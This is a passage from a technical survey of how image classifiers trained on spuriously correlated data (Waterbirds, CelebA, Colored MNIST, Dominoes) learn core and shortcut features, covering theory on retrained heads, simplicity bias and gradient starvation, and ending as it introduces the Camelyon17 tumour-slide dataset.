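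Camera settings had a similar effect in models trained on captions. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million images that differed in how strongly camera settings were linked to topic. Models trained on the set with the strongest link were worse at matching pictures of the same object taken with different types of camera. DINO models, which train without labels or captions, were less sensitive to these traces but still affected. This may be partly because DINOv2's training blurs images and alters their colours. When Stojnić and colleagues added such changes to ordinary ImageNet training, a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

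These traces are another set of features that a new head can misuse. Balancing the held-out data by bird and background does not balance it by camera, so if most of the waterbird pictures came from one camera, DFR could learn to rely on that camera's traces.

### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps models extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the task data. If so, a larger pretrained model would do better on night-time photographs after training on daytime ones, but would still learn to associate waterbirds with water.

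Their argument starts from a linear classifier trained with logistic loss. Let *w₀* be its initial weights, which may come from pretraining. If the training inputs span only some of the possible directions, gradient descent ends at

*ŵ* = *w*\* + *P*⊥*w₀*

where *w*\* depends only on the training data and *P*⊥ keeps the part of *w₀* in directions that the data never use. Take the noisy toy example, in which the best weights were 2 for the shape and 2.94 for the background. Add a third coordinate for how the bird looks at night, which is 0 in every training image. An input of 0 never changes its weight, so pretraining determines how the classifier treats night-time pictures. The other two weights end at 2 and 2.94 wherever they start, even if pretraining had set the background's weight to zero.

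The theorem requires that no classifier can separate the training data perfectly, but large networks often can. More importantly, it treats the features as fixed, whereas pretraining mainly works by changing them. If pretraining halves the noise in the shape coordinate, the weight on the shape rises from 2 to 8 while the weight on the background stays at 2.94, and accuracy on the minority groups rises from 32% to 90%. Cleaner core features can therefore protect against a biased dataset even with an ordinary head.

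Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure something narrower than this gain, which they call effective robustness. They work out how accuracy on shifted data rises with ordinary accuracy among networks trained from scratch, then count only the amount by which a pretrained network exceeds that trend. In the toy example, average accuracy on the biased data also rises, from 96% to 99%, so some or all of the minority's improvement would not count.

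By this measure, the evidence for their rule is consistent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. No pretrained network was more than 1.8 points above the trend on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original, but some were far above it on sketches. They then separated out the sketches that looked most like ordinary ImageNet images and found that pretraining helped much more on the remaining ones.

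They also created four shifts. In one, a colour tint that had matched the label in training no longer did, and in another, the classes became more or less common. Neither shift added anything new to the test images, and pretrained models gained almost nothing over the trend. In the other two, the test images had tints that were absent from training or were upside down, and pretraining helped substantially.

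The survey's CelebA results agree with this. None of the 78 networks, despite very different pretraining, exceeded 51% accuracy on the worst group with its original head, while new heads reached up to 92.2%. On Waterbirds, however, stronger pretraining clearly helped against the bias. A fine-tuned ConvNeXt Large scored 88.9% on the worst group with its original head, about 20 points more than a ResNet-50. DINOv2 with ordinary heads improved by a similar amount from the smallest model to the largest. Average accuracy rose too, so effective robustness may have changed much less.

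The difference may arise because pretraining can make bird types almost unmistakable, whereas the line between blond and not blond is vague. If hair colour remains uncertain even with excellent features, gender remains useful as extra evidence. The rule therefore seems right that better pretraining may leave a bias in place, but too strong if it means that pretraining cannot reduce the harm.

The boundary between the two kinds of failure is also less clear when the correlation is perfect. The MetaShift training data contains no cats outdoors, so classifying one requires extrapolation by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition. Large DINOv2 models did this fairly well, while CLIP failed on the corresponding version of Waterbirds, so knowing that a shift requires extrapolation doesn't tell us whether a particular encoder will handle it.

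Their results do support combining pretraining with a new head. On satellite images, CLIP pretraining and DFR each improved effective robustness in the worst region, and the combination improved it most. Pretraining and DFR mostly corrected different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. This fits the survey, where a better network and a new head each added about 10 points.

Good pretraining may also reduce the amount of unbiased data needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 CelebA pictures of women and edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images gave a more robust classifier than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, although the small set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but were much less accurate, even with many more examples. Because fine-tuning updated the whole network, the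 experiment does not show how much of the robustness came from a better head and how much from better features.

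## Two small networks whose learned features can be calculated

Networks trained on biased data usually keep a usable core feature, but the experiments so far do not explain why. If the background already predicts 95% of the labels, it isn't obvious that a network would learn the bird's shape at all. Two papers from 2023 calculate which features two-layer networks learn in this situation.

### Two noisy clues in a linear network

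Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, treat the label as a number *y*. With one core feature *x₁* and one spurious feature *x₂*, their training data follow

*y* = *x₁* + core noise

*x₂* = *y* + spurious noise

In the test data, *x₂* is noise that carries no information about the label. Core noise makes the label differ from what the core feature predicts, as when someone mislabels a bird. Spurious noise weakens the correlation between background and label, as when a waterbird appears on land. *C* and *S* are the variances of the core noise and the spurious noise.

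Like the one in Kumar and colleagues' example, the network has two linear layers, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. A prediction *a·x₁* + (1 − *a*)*x₂* misses the label by −*a* times the core noise plus (1 − *a*) times the spurious noise. Its mean squared error is *a*²*C* + (1 − *a*)²*S*, which is smallest at

*a* = *S*/(*C* + *S*)

This is above zero whenever the spurious feature is imperfect. The network learns the core feature because the spurious feature leaves errors that the core feature can reduce.

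Suppose the representation is a single number, *a·x₁* + (1 − *a*)*x₂*. A new head can only rescale it. Dividing by *a* restores the core feature's coefficient to 1 and gives *x₁* + (*C*/*S*)*x₂*. But *x₂* is now noise with variance *S*, so it adds *C*²/*S* to the unavoidable error *C*, for a total of (1 + *C*/*S*)*C*.

Ye and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for networks with many inputs. If *C* is smaller than *S*, then after training for time *t*

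test error with a new head ≤ (1 + *C*/*S*)*C* + a term that shrinks like 1/*t*

If *C* is larger than *S*, the error ends up at least (1 + *K·C*/*S*)*C*, where *K* lies between 0 and ½ and depends on the learned weights. Retraining the head therefore comes close to the best possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise. In the limit of long training, the algebra behind the upper bound holds whether *C* is smaller or larger than *S*, so the guarantee weakens gradually as *C*/*S* grows, with no sudden change where the two are equal.

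The next table works through one example on each side, for a core feature with variance 1 and a representation of one number.

| | Core noise smaller | Core noise larger |
|---|---|---|
| Core noise *C*, spurious noise *S* | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1 |
| Learned feature | 0.8*x₁* + 0.2*x₂* | 0.2*x₁* + 0.8*x₂* |
| Training error | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Test error, old head | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| Test error, new head | 0.12 | 1.02 |
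| Lowest possible test error | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The two networks fit their training data equally well. After retraining, the first recovers 98% of the variation that the core feature explains, and the second only 38%.

The damage comes from mixing *x₁* and *x₂*, since a new head that received them separately could ignore *x₂* at any noise level. Kirichenko and colleagues observed that the logits of bird and background roughly add together, but this does not rule out mixing, because in this linear network the two contributions add exactly even when a single number combines both.

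Waterbirds is on the favourable side of the condition, since it has no deliberate label errors and 5% of its backgrounds are mismatched. The condition does not predict what networks learn from Waterbirds when the mismatched images are removed, because both noises are then zero. Every mix fits that training data perfectly, so the pretrained starting weights determine which one the network learns.

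### Freeze then Train

Labels push the network towards whichever feature has less noise, so Ye and colleagues propose to choose some of the features without labels. Their method, Freeze then Train, has four steps:

1. Run the training images through a pretrained network and find the directions in which the representations vary most (principal component analysis). This step uses no labels.
2. Freeze these directions as a fixed share of the final representation, usually a quarter.
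3. Train a second copy of the pretrained network with ERM to supply the remaining features, with one head on top of both parts.
4. Fit a new head on data without the spurious correlation.

In the example with large core noise, the direction of greatest variation is *x₁* + 1.28*x₂*, while ERM learns a multiple of *x₁* + 4*x₂*. A head with access to both can compute four times the first minus 1.28 times the second, which equals 2.72*x₁* and contains no background. Ye and colleagues proved that their method reaches the lowest possible error in the linear model at almost every noise level, provided it freezes enough directions.

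They tested the theory by flipping labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, in the training data and the data for the new head but not in the test data. To make gender a strong shortcut, they removed most of the non-blond women from CelebA's training set, which left 6% spurious noise. The table gives worst-group accuracies after retraining the head. "Frozen only" means every feature came from the pretrained network.

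| Core noise | Waterbirds, frozen only | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Freeze then Train | CelebA, frozen only | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

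These groups depend only on the background or the gender, because flipped labels would have put images in the wrong groups, so the figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

On Waterbirds, ERM lost more than 7 points as the noise rose. Training had damaged the features. The new head's noisy labels can't explain the loss, because heads fitted to equally noisy labels on the frozen features stayed near 93%. Freeze then Train prevented most of the loss, but once the noise reached 6% it did no better than keeping the pretrained features frozen.

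On Waterbirds, the damage appeared at about the point where core noise overtook spurious noise, as the condition suggests. But on CelebA, ERM features were still slightly better than frozen ones at 10% core noise, well above the 6% spurious noise. The theorems compare the trained features with the best possible predictor, and don't determine whether training improves on a particular pretrained network.

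Label noise also hurt methods that emphasize misclassified examples. Two of them fell to about 78% on Waterbirds at 10% noise, presumably because they could not distinguish mislabelled birds from rare ones. AFR relies on the same signal, but this experiment did not include it.

Ye and colleagues also fitted new heads on the test domain, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues did. Freeze then Train reached 94.1% on PACS, compared with 91.7% for ERM, and beat ERM by 2 to 3 points on Office-Home and VLCS. But its frozen directions are useless if the starting weights are random, and it may do no better than ERM if no unsupervised method finds the core feature.

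### How fast each feature grows

Ye and colleagues' theory is mainly about where training ends. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, followed the features step by step in a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each patch of an image. One patch contains only noise. The other is

*y·u·v₁* + *y·s·v₂*

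where *y* is the label, +1 or −1, and *v₁* and *v₂* are the directions of the core and spurious features. The sign *u* is −1 with probability *p* and +1 otherwise, so the core feature contradicts the label in a share *p* of the images. The sign *s* is −1 with probability *q*. The value of *p* is the same in every environment, while *q* varies. Each filter starts from small random weights, and Chen and colleagues tracked how much of *v₁* and *v₂* it gained.

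Their main example is Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The digit's shape contradicts the label in 25% of the images. The colour contradicts the label in 10% of the images in one training environment and 20% in the other. At test time, however, the colour contradicts the label in most images.

At the start of training, a feature grows in proportion to how much more often it agrees with the label than contradicts it. This difference, 1 − 2*p*, is 0.5 for shape and on average 0.7 for colour, so colour grows 1.4 times as fast. Growth slows as the predictions improve, and the weights with the lowest average loss are ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for shape and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for colour. Chen and colleagues proved that in such cases both features converge and the spurious one gains more at every step. The trained network has learned shape too, but it predicts the label that colour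 indicates whenever the two disagree.

They conclude that this explains the success of new heads, but the simplest version of their model does not support that conclusion. It has no nonlinear step after the filters and its output weights are fixed, so every filter gains shape and colour in the same proportion. The representation then holds many copies of one mixture, which differ only through their small random starting weights. A new head would have only these small differences to separate shape from colour. The network has learned the core feature in the sense that its filters respond to it, which is weaker than representing it separately.

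### What an invariance penalty can add

Chen and colleagues next asked whether a later training stage can supply a core feature that ERM has missed. They studied IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization. It multiplies all the network's outputs by a factor *k* and adds a penalty for each environment *e*:

(d*Lₑ*/d*k* at *k* = 1)²

where *Lₑ* is the average loss in that environment. The penalty is zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss.

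A network that always outputs zero incurs no penalty. Chen and colleagues proved that a network trained with a heavy penalty from the start learns almost nothing of either feature. The penalty becomes useful after enough ERM training. With weights of 1.10 and 1.73, larger outputs would reduce the loss in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, while smaller outputs would reduce it in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time. The environments differ only in how reliable colour is, so moving weight from colour to shape reduces this conflict.

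They argue that if ERM has learned colour but almost no shape, the first step with the penalty shrinks the shape feature further. But whether it does depends on colour's weight. If shape has a weight of zero and colour has a weight of 1, larger outputs would reduce the loss in both environments, and adding a small weight on shape raises the penalty. If colour's weight is 1.73, adding the same small weight on shape lowers the penalty. The penalty can therefore fail to create a missing feature, but a result about one step does not show that it always will.

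In their experiments, IRMv1 reached 59.8% accuracy on Colored MNIST with a frozen feature extractor from ERM, and 67.3% when it could change the extractor. The flipped labels limit a classifier that uses only shape to about 75%. The ERM extractor could evidently still be improved, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

### Forcing the network to learn something new

Chen and colleagues' remedy is Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), which uses the network's mistakes to find features it lacks. After a first round of ERM, it sorts the training images into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. The next round trains the extractor with a new head and minimizes

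the highest loss among the full training set and the sets of mistakes + *λ* × the loss of the old heads on the images they had classified correctly

The first part requires the network to learn something new, and the second preserves what it has already learned. The experiments used a version that needs less computation and retains information only from the latest round.

Colored MNIST shows why the first part needs both kinds of set. A classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images. On its mistakes, colour always contradicts the label, so reversing the colour rule would classify those images perfectly but fail on most of the others. Shape is right about 75% of the time on both sets. The measured accuracies come close to these predictions:

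| Round | All training images | Images classified correctly before | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | not applicable | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |

The third round went back to colour and destroyed what the second had learned. The drop in the middle column is the signal to stop after round two.

With the extractor frozen, IRMv1 scored 70.6% on FeAT's features, about 11 points more than on ERM's. An ERM head on the same features scored only 17.3%. The better features helped only when the training method also stopped the head from relying on colour.

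The gains were much smaller on real data. Chen and colleagues fitted DFR heads to both kinds of features on five datasets, including satellite photographs, wildlife pictures and online comments. FeAT raised the scores by 0 to 1.6 points. When they trained the final model with ordinary ERM instead, FeAT raised worst-group accuracy on the comments from 55.5% to 68.1%. So on these datasets FeAT made the core features easier for an ordinary head to use, but it found few that ERM had missed altogether. Either ERM had already learned most of what was available or FeAT could not find the rest.

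### When the network has to construct the core feature

In both analyses, the core feature is already a direction in the input, so it is easy to obtain. In a photograph, no weighted sum of pixels measures the shape of a bird, so the network has to build that feature over many layers. The two models show how training divides weight between features already present in the input. They also simplify training, since Ye and colleagues assume unlimited data and Chen and colleagues train only one layer.

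*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removes several of these simplifications. The network has a nonlinear step, and both of its layers are trained. The label depends on whether two inputs have different signs, so neither input is informative alone and the network must combine them. A third input, the spurious feature, agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples.

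They proved that if this share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut. Once the shortcut classifies the majority correctly, those examples produce almost no gradient, so the network learns the harder feature more slowly. ERM therefore does not always learn both features.

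With a larger minority, the core feature emerged later in their simulations, though they could prove this only for an idealized single neuron. Some neurons then responded mainly to the core feature and others mainly to the spurious one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had also found such separate subnetworks and offered them as a reason retraining the last layer works. This separation, which the linear models lack, lets a new last layer ignore the neurons that carry the spurious feature.

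### Adding pretraining to the theory

Neither 2023 theory includes pretraining on large and varied data, which supplied most of the useful features in the Waterbirds experiments. The closest explanation of why such pretraining gives rich representations is from Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that a vector *z* of hidden factors, such as shape, colour and position, generates each image. The images of class *c* cluster around a vector *v_c*, with a spread set by *κ*. If all classes are equally common, the log-odds between classes *c* and *d* are

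*κ*(*v_c* − *v_d*)·*z*

An ideal classifier has to reproduce these values, and since its head is linear, they must be linear functions of its representation. With two classes, this fixes only one combination of the hidden factors, but with 1,000 classes it can fix up to 999. Reizinger and colleagues proved that if the classes are numerous and spread out enough, the representation contains every hidden factor up to a linear transformation, including factors that aren't named in any label. Their result assumes perfect training and applies equally to spurious and core factors. It doesn't cover fine-tuning on biased data.

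*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses that next stage in simpler networks, where each input has its own path to the output. It derives the penalty that fine-tuning implicitly places on each feature, which is lower for features that pretraining used. With starting weights of moderate size, the penalty on a small weight is about 5.5 times lower for a feature that had a weight of 1 after pretraining than for an unused one. The model has no spurious correlation, but the formula lowers the penalty in the same way for any feature that pretraining used, which would include backgrounds.

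In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, the task requires all the pretrained features and one new one. The amount of data needed to learn the new feature grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, regardless of how many features the network learned in pretraining. That much data is not enough for a network that starts from random weights. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how pretraining can also limit later learning in a two-layer linear network. The mix of pretraining data determines which features the network starts with, and in the idealized version, a feature that is completely absent at the start of later training stays absent.

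These analyses explain how fine-tuning can reuse pretrained features and sometimes add to them. There is still no theory of the full sequence behind the Waterbirds results, because none of these analyses covers varied pretraining, fine-tuning on a spurious correlation, and a new head together.

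## Synthetic images in which an easy feature hides a hard one

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, a strong enough shortcut keeps the network from learning the core feature. Photographs are a poor test of this because researchers don't control how hard a bird is to recognize or how much pretraining has already taught the network. Several teams have therefore built datasets with two known features, one easy and one hard, and trained networks on them, mostly from random weights. Their results are the strongest evidence that a network can fail to learn a feature it needs.

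### Digits stacked on cars and trucks

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images whose top half is a handwritten digit from MNIST and whose bottom half is a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Later papers call such images Dominoes. In one class, a zero always appears above a car, and in the other, a one appears above a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but the digits are far easier to tell apart than the photographs.

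To find out which half of the image a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while replacing the photographs changed neither its accuracy nor the distribution of its scores. The network was as confident about a zero above a truck as about a zero above a car. The results were the same for all four network designs they tried, including ResNet-50. One of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

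Shah and colleagues call this extreme simplicity bias. They also built numerical data in which they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, by counting the straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one piece, because all the positive examples lie on one side of a point. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so the boundary needs four. Networks relied entirely on the one linear feature even when the data contained 249 slab features that predicted the label equally well. Without the linear feature, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

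The bias persisted even when the easy feature was the worse predictor. In one experiment, the linear feature could correctly classify only 95% of the examples, while each of the 7-slab features could classify all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and were about 95% accurate on new data. Their training accuracy was 98% to nearly 100%, so they had presumably memorized most of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified.

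Replacing half an image tests only which features a network uses. Shah and colleagues also proved a result about the weights, for a network with one hidden layer and data with one linear and one 3-slab feature. After a short period of training, the hidden layer's weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values. The theorem uses the hinge loss, whose gradient is zero for any example with a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so an example stops affecting the weights once the linear feature gives it such a score.

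### Looking for the hard half in the representation

Kirichenko and colleagues returned to Dominoes to test whether a new head could use the hard half of the image. They kept zeros and ones on top and, in separate versions, put sevens and nines, Fashion-MNIST coats and dresses, or CIFAR cars and trucks below. The bottom half was the core feature because it always determined the label, and the top digit agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights for 500 passes through the data, then fitted a new head on balanced images.

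When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy with the original head was 0% for all three kinds of picture, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training pictures, the network learned the hard bottom half well, and a new head came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

Blacking out the digit, as in the test of birds on grey, would have been less reliable here. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so an empty top half may look more like a one, and a network could still use the top half after the digit was removed.

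A high score with a new head can also be misleading, because features learned from the top digits may happen to help classify the bottom pictures. To measure this effect, Kirichenko and colleagues added a baseline in which they trained a network on the top digits alone and then fitted a head to classify the bottom pictures.

| Bottom half | Baseline, trained on top digits only | New head after training with 100% agreement | New head after training with 95% or 99% agreement |
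|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 9 | 92.5% | 99% | above the baseline |
| Coats and dresses | 92.1% | about the same as the baseline | above the baseline |
| Cars and trucks | 61.4% | about the same as the baseline | above the baseline |

At 100% agreement, only the sevens and nines give clear evidence that the network learned the hard half. The coats and dresses remained easy to decode, but a network that had never trained on clothes did about as well. For the cars and trucks, the baseline is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a new head has little information to use. This is the clearest case so far in which the claim about the head fails.

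A second experiment shows the decline in more detail. It used coloured digits in five classes, each with its own colour, and a small convolutional network. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Images with their class's colour | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. DFR therefore recovered nearly all of the accuracy at correlations up to 95%, by which point the original head had lost more than half of its accuracy. At correlations of 99.5% and above, some of the loss was in the features. The experiment has no baseline, so part of the 77.3% may reflect digit information that a network passes on without learning anything about digits.

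### Features that training suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared which features could be decoded from networks before and after training. Each image showed one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these features, and fitted linear decoders to the upper layers to predict all three.

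Colour, shape and texture were all decodable well above chance before any training. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When the features were independent, training the network to classify one feature made that feature more decodable, unless it was already at the maximum. The other two became less decodable but stayed above chance.

They then made two features perfectly redundant, for example by giving every shape its own colour. The networks favoured whichever feature had been easier to decode before training. With shape and colour redundant, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, while shape was less decodable from two of AlexNet's layers than before training. With shape and texture redundant, the networks favoured shape and partly suppressed texture. Training can therefore remove information about a feature even when that feature predicts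 every label.

This happened only when the easier feature also predicted the label perfectly. When one feature determined the label and another matched it in at most 90% of the images, the feature that determined the label always became more decodable. Waterbirds has this same arrangement, and the result supports the view that biased training leaves core features intact.

In their last, less favourable experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 bits. The easy feature was a linear function of the first 16 bits, and the hard one required an XOR calculation on the rest. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature matched only 80% of the time. The hard feature could be reliably decoded only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones, so a new head could not have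 recovered the feature when the network wasn't using it. The training set had only 256 examples, but these were enough for the network to use the hard feature when the easy one was uninformative.

The linear theory of Ye and colleagues would predict the opposite preference because the hard feature was less noisy, but the theory does not cover features that a network has to construct.

### Gradient starvation

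Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, offer an explanation based on the loss. Let *m* be an example's margin, meaning its score on the side of the correct label. With the logistic loss, each example pushes on the weights with a strength of

1/(1 + exp(*m*))

At the start of training, *m* is about 0 and the strength is 0.5. Once the easy feature has raised the margin to 4, the strength falls to about 0.018. The hard feature could still improve the prediction, but the gradient for learning it is 28 times weaker. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves, where training no longer pushes a network to learn chess once it has learned to follow the arrows.

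Under their formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a very wide network that behaves like a linear model, when two features of unequal strength occur together in the training examples.

A slight change in the data can make a network ignore a harder feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap, the network learned to rely on the horizontal coordinate alone. Training for longer, switching to the optimizer Adam and adding standard regularizers made no difference.

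Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's squared scores. This discourages the network from becoming very confident through one feature, so the examples keep producing a gradient. On Colored MNIST, where 75% is the ceiling, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they chose the settings using the test environment. On CelebA, a variant raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

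A new head trained on the features from ordinary training reaches 88.3% on CelebA, so the CelebA gain does not show that ordinary training had failed to learn hair colour. Starvation here refers to how strongly the network responds to a feature. In the theory, the features hardly change during training, so the theory cannot distinguish a feature the network never learned from one that the head underweights.

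### Why a few exceptions make such a difference

Qiu and colleagues, in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much the hard feature is slowed down when the easy one is imperfect. Let *λ* be the share of training examples in which the two features agree. A network that has learned only the easy feature does best to assign a probability of *λ* to the label it indicates, which corresponds to a score of ln(*λ*/(1 − *λ*)). The examples that agree then each push with a strength of 1 − *λ*, and the exceptions push with a strength of *λ*. Averaged over the data, this gives

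*λ*(1 − *λ*) + (1 − *λ*)*λ* = 2*λ*(1 − *λ*)

Without the correlation, *λ* is ½ and the result is ½. The easy feature therefore reduces the gradient for the hard one to 4*λ*(1 − *λ*) times its value without the correlation.

| Agreement, *λ* | Score from the easy feature | Gradient left for the hard feature | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19% | 5 times |
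| 99% | 4.60 | 4% | 25 times |
| 100% | no limit | falls to 0 | no limit |

The exceptions supply half of the remaining gradient, however rare they are. This explains much of the Dominoes results. Training for 500 passes may make up for even a 25-fold slowdown. With no exceptions, the gradient keeps shrinking as the network grows more confident, and the network may never learn the hard feature.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with features whose difficulty they could set precisely. One kind was parity, the product of a chosen number of inputs that are each +1 or −1, which becomes much harder to learn as the number grows. They trained a two-layer network on a continuous supply of new examples. Easier spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one nearly as hard as the core feature slowed learning substantially. Agreement between the two features made little difference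 up to about 80%, after which training times rose steeply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

At high levels of agreement, the spurious feature remained decodable and kept its weight in the head even after the network had learned the core feature. The loss also explains this, because the spurious feature still adds useful evidence as long as the network is less than certain about the core feature. At about 60% agreement, the network gradually lost the spurious feature.

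The subnetworks for the two features overlapped very little. On Dominoes, a head fitted to the core feature gave substantial weight to 86 neurons, and a head fitted to the spurious feature gave substantial weight to 81. Only 5 neurons were in both groups. In the parity experiment, the original head's average weight on core neurons was 1.6 times its average weight on spurious neurons. Retraining the head on balanced data raised this ratio to 57, while retraining it on the biased data raised the ratio only to 3.6.

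It is tempting to conclude that whichever feature comes first decides the outcome. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for this. In their model, the spurious feature is learned first if

*βₛ*(2*α* − 1) > *β_c*

where *βₛ* and *β_c* are the strengths of the spurious and core features and *α* is the share of examples in which they agree. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be 1.11 times as strong, and at 100% it only needs to be stronger. The condition barely changes over the range in which the Dominoes networks go from learning the cars and trucks to missing them. So the order of learning says little about whether the second feature will be learned at all.

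The two stages can also overlap. When Qiu and colleagues used cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the spurious one, networks learned both at once. Methods that use early mistakes to find rare groups then identified those groups poorly, and retraining with more weight on the suspected examples gave a worst-group accuracy of only 53%.

### Data, optimizers and pretraining

The slowdown formula assumes an unlimited supply of examples. With a fixed training set, a network can memorize the exceptions, which then also stop producing a gradient. This probably explains why Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the slabs, even though the linear feature was wrong on 5% of the examples. In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments with a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many networks had also learned the core feature poorly by the end of training.

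*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains which feature a network learns by the amount of training data. It treats the network as a program that compresses the labels. A complex feature takes more bits to describe, so the network favors it only when it saves more than those extra bits in encoding the labels. Suppose the hard feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the easy one but predicts every label. If the easy feature is right 95% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the hard feature gives better compression after around 3,500 examples. At 99%, the correction takes 0.08 bits per example, and the hard feature needs about 12,400 examples. At 100%, there are no mistakes to correct, so the easy feature always gives better compression. In the paper's experiments on partly synthetic data, networks moved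 from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

The optimizer also matters, at least when the correlation is imperfect. On Dominoes with cars and trucks, where the easy and hard features agreed in 95% of images, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam learned richer features than plain stochastic gradient descent and did better when the correlation broke. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of digits and varied its brightness. Muon, a newer optimizer, learned the pixel and the digit at similar rates. This helped when the pixel was bright, but gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature.

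In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the digits and CIFAR photographs in successive rounds of projected gradient descent, which restricts how the weights can move. Networks from later rounds represented the photographs substantially better in their middle layers, so the easy digits need not permanently keep a network from learning the photographs' features. But in a broader image test, ensembles trained this way did no better than ordinary ones.

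Pretraining changes the problem more fundamentally, because the network no longer has to learn the hard feature while the easy one reduces its gradient. In the settings they tried, Qiu and colleagues found that an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 learned the core feature of Dominoes almost regardless of how easy the spurious feature was or how often the two features agreed. Both factors clearly affected how well the core feature was learned when training started from random weights.

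Waterbirds follows the same pattern. A ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on it from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, which DFR raised only to 53.9%. On CelebA, where pretraining matters less, DFR still reached 85.0%.

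## Tumour slides and ensembles: features that a single network misses

In the synthetic images, researchers knew which feature a network had missed because they had put it there. Nobody has a complete list of the useful features in a tissue sample, so evidence that a network missed one has to come from comparing networks, for example by showing that a second network trained on the same images can use a feature that the first cannot.

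Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains a tumour. Hospitals may differ in their equipment and procedures, so a network can learn signs of a tumour that do not carry over to another hospital. In the standard version of the task, researchers train on 302,436 images from three hospitals and test on 85,054 images from a fourth. They choose the settings using held-out images from either the training hospitals or the fifth hospital.

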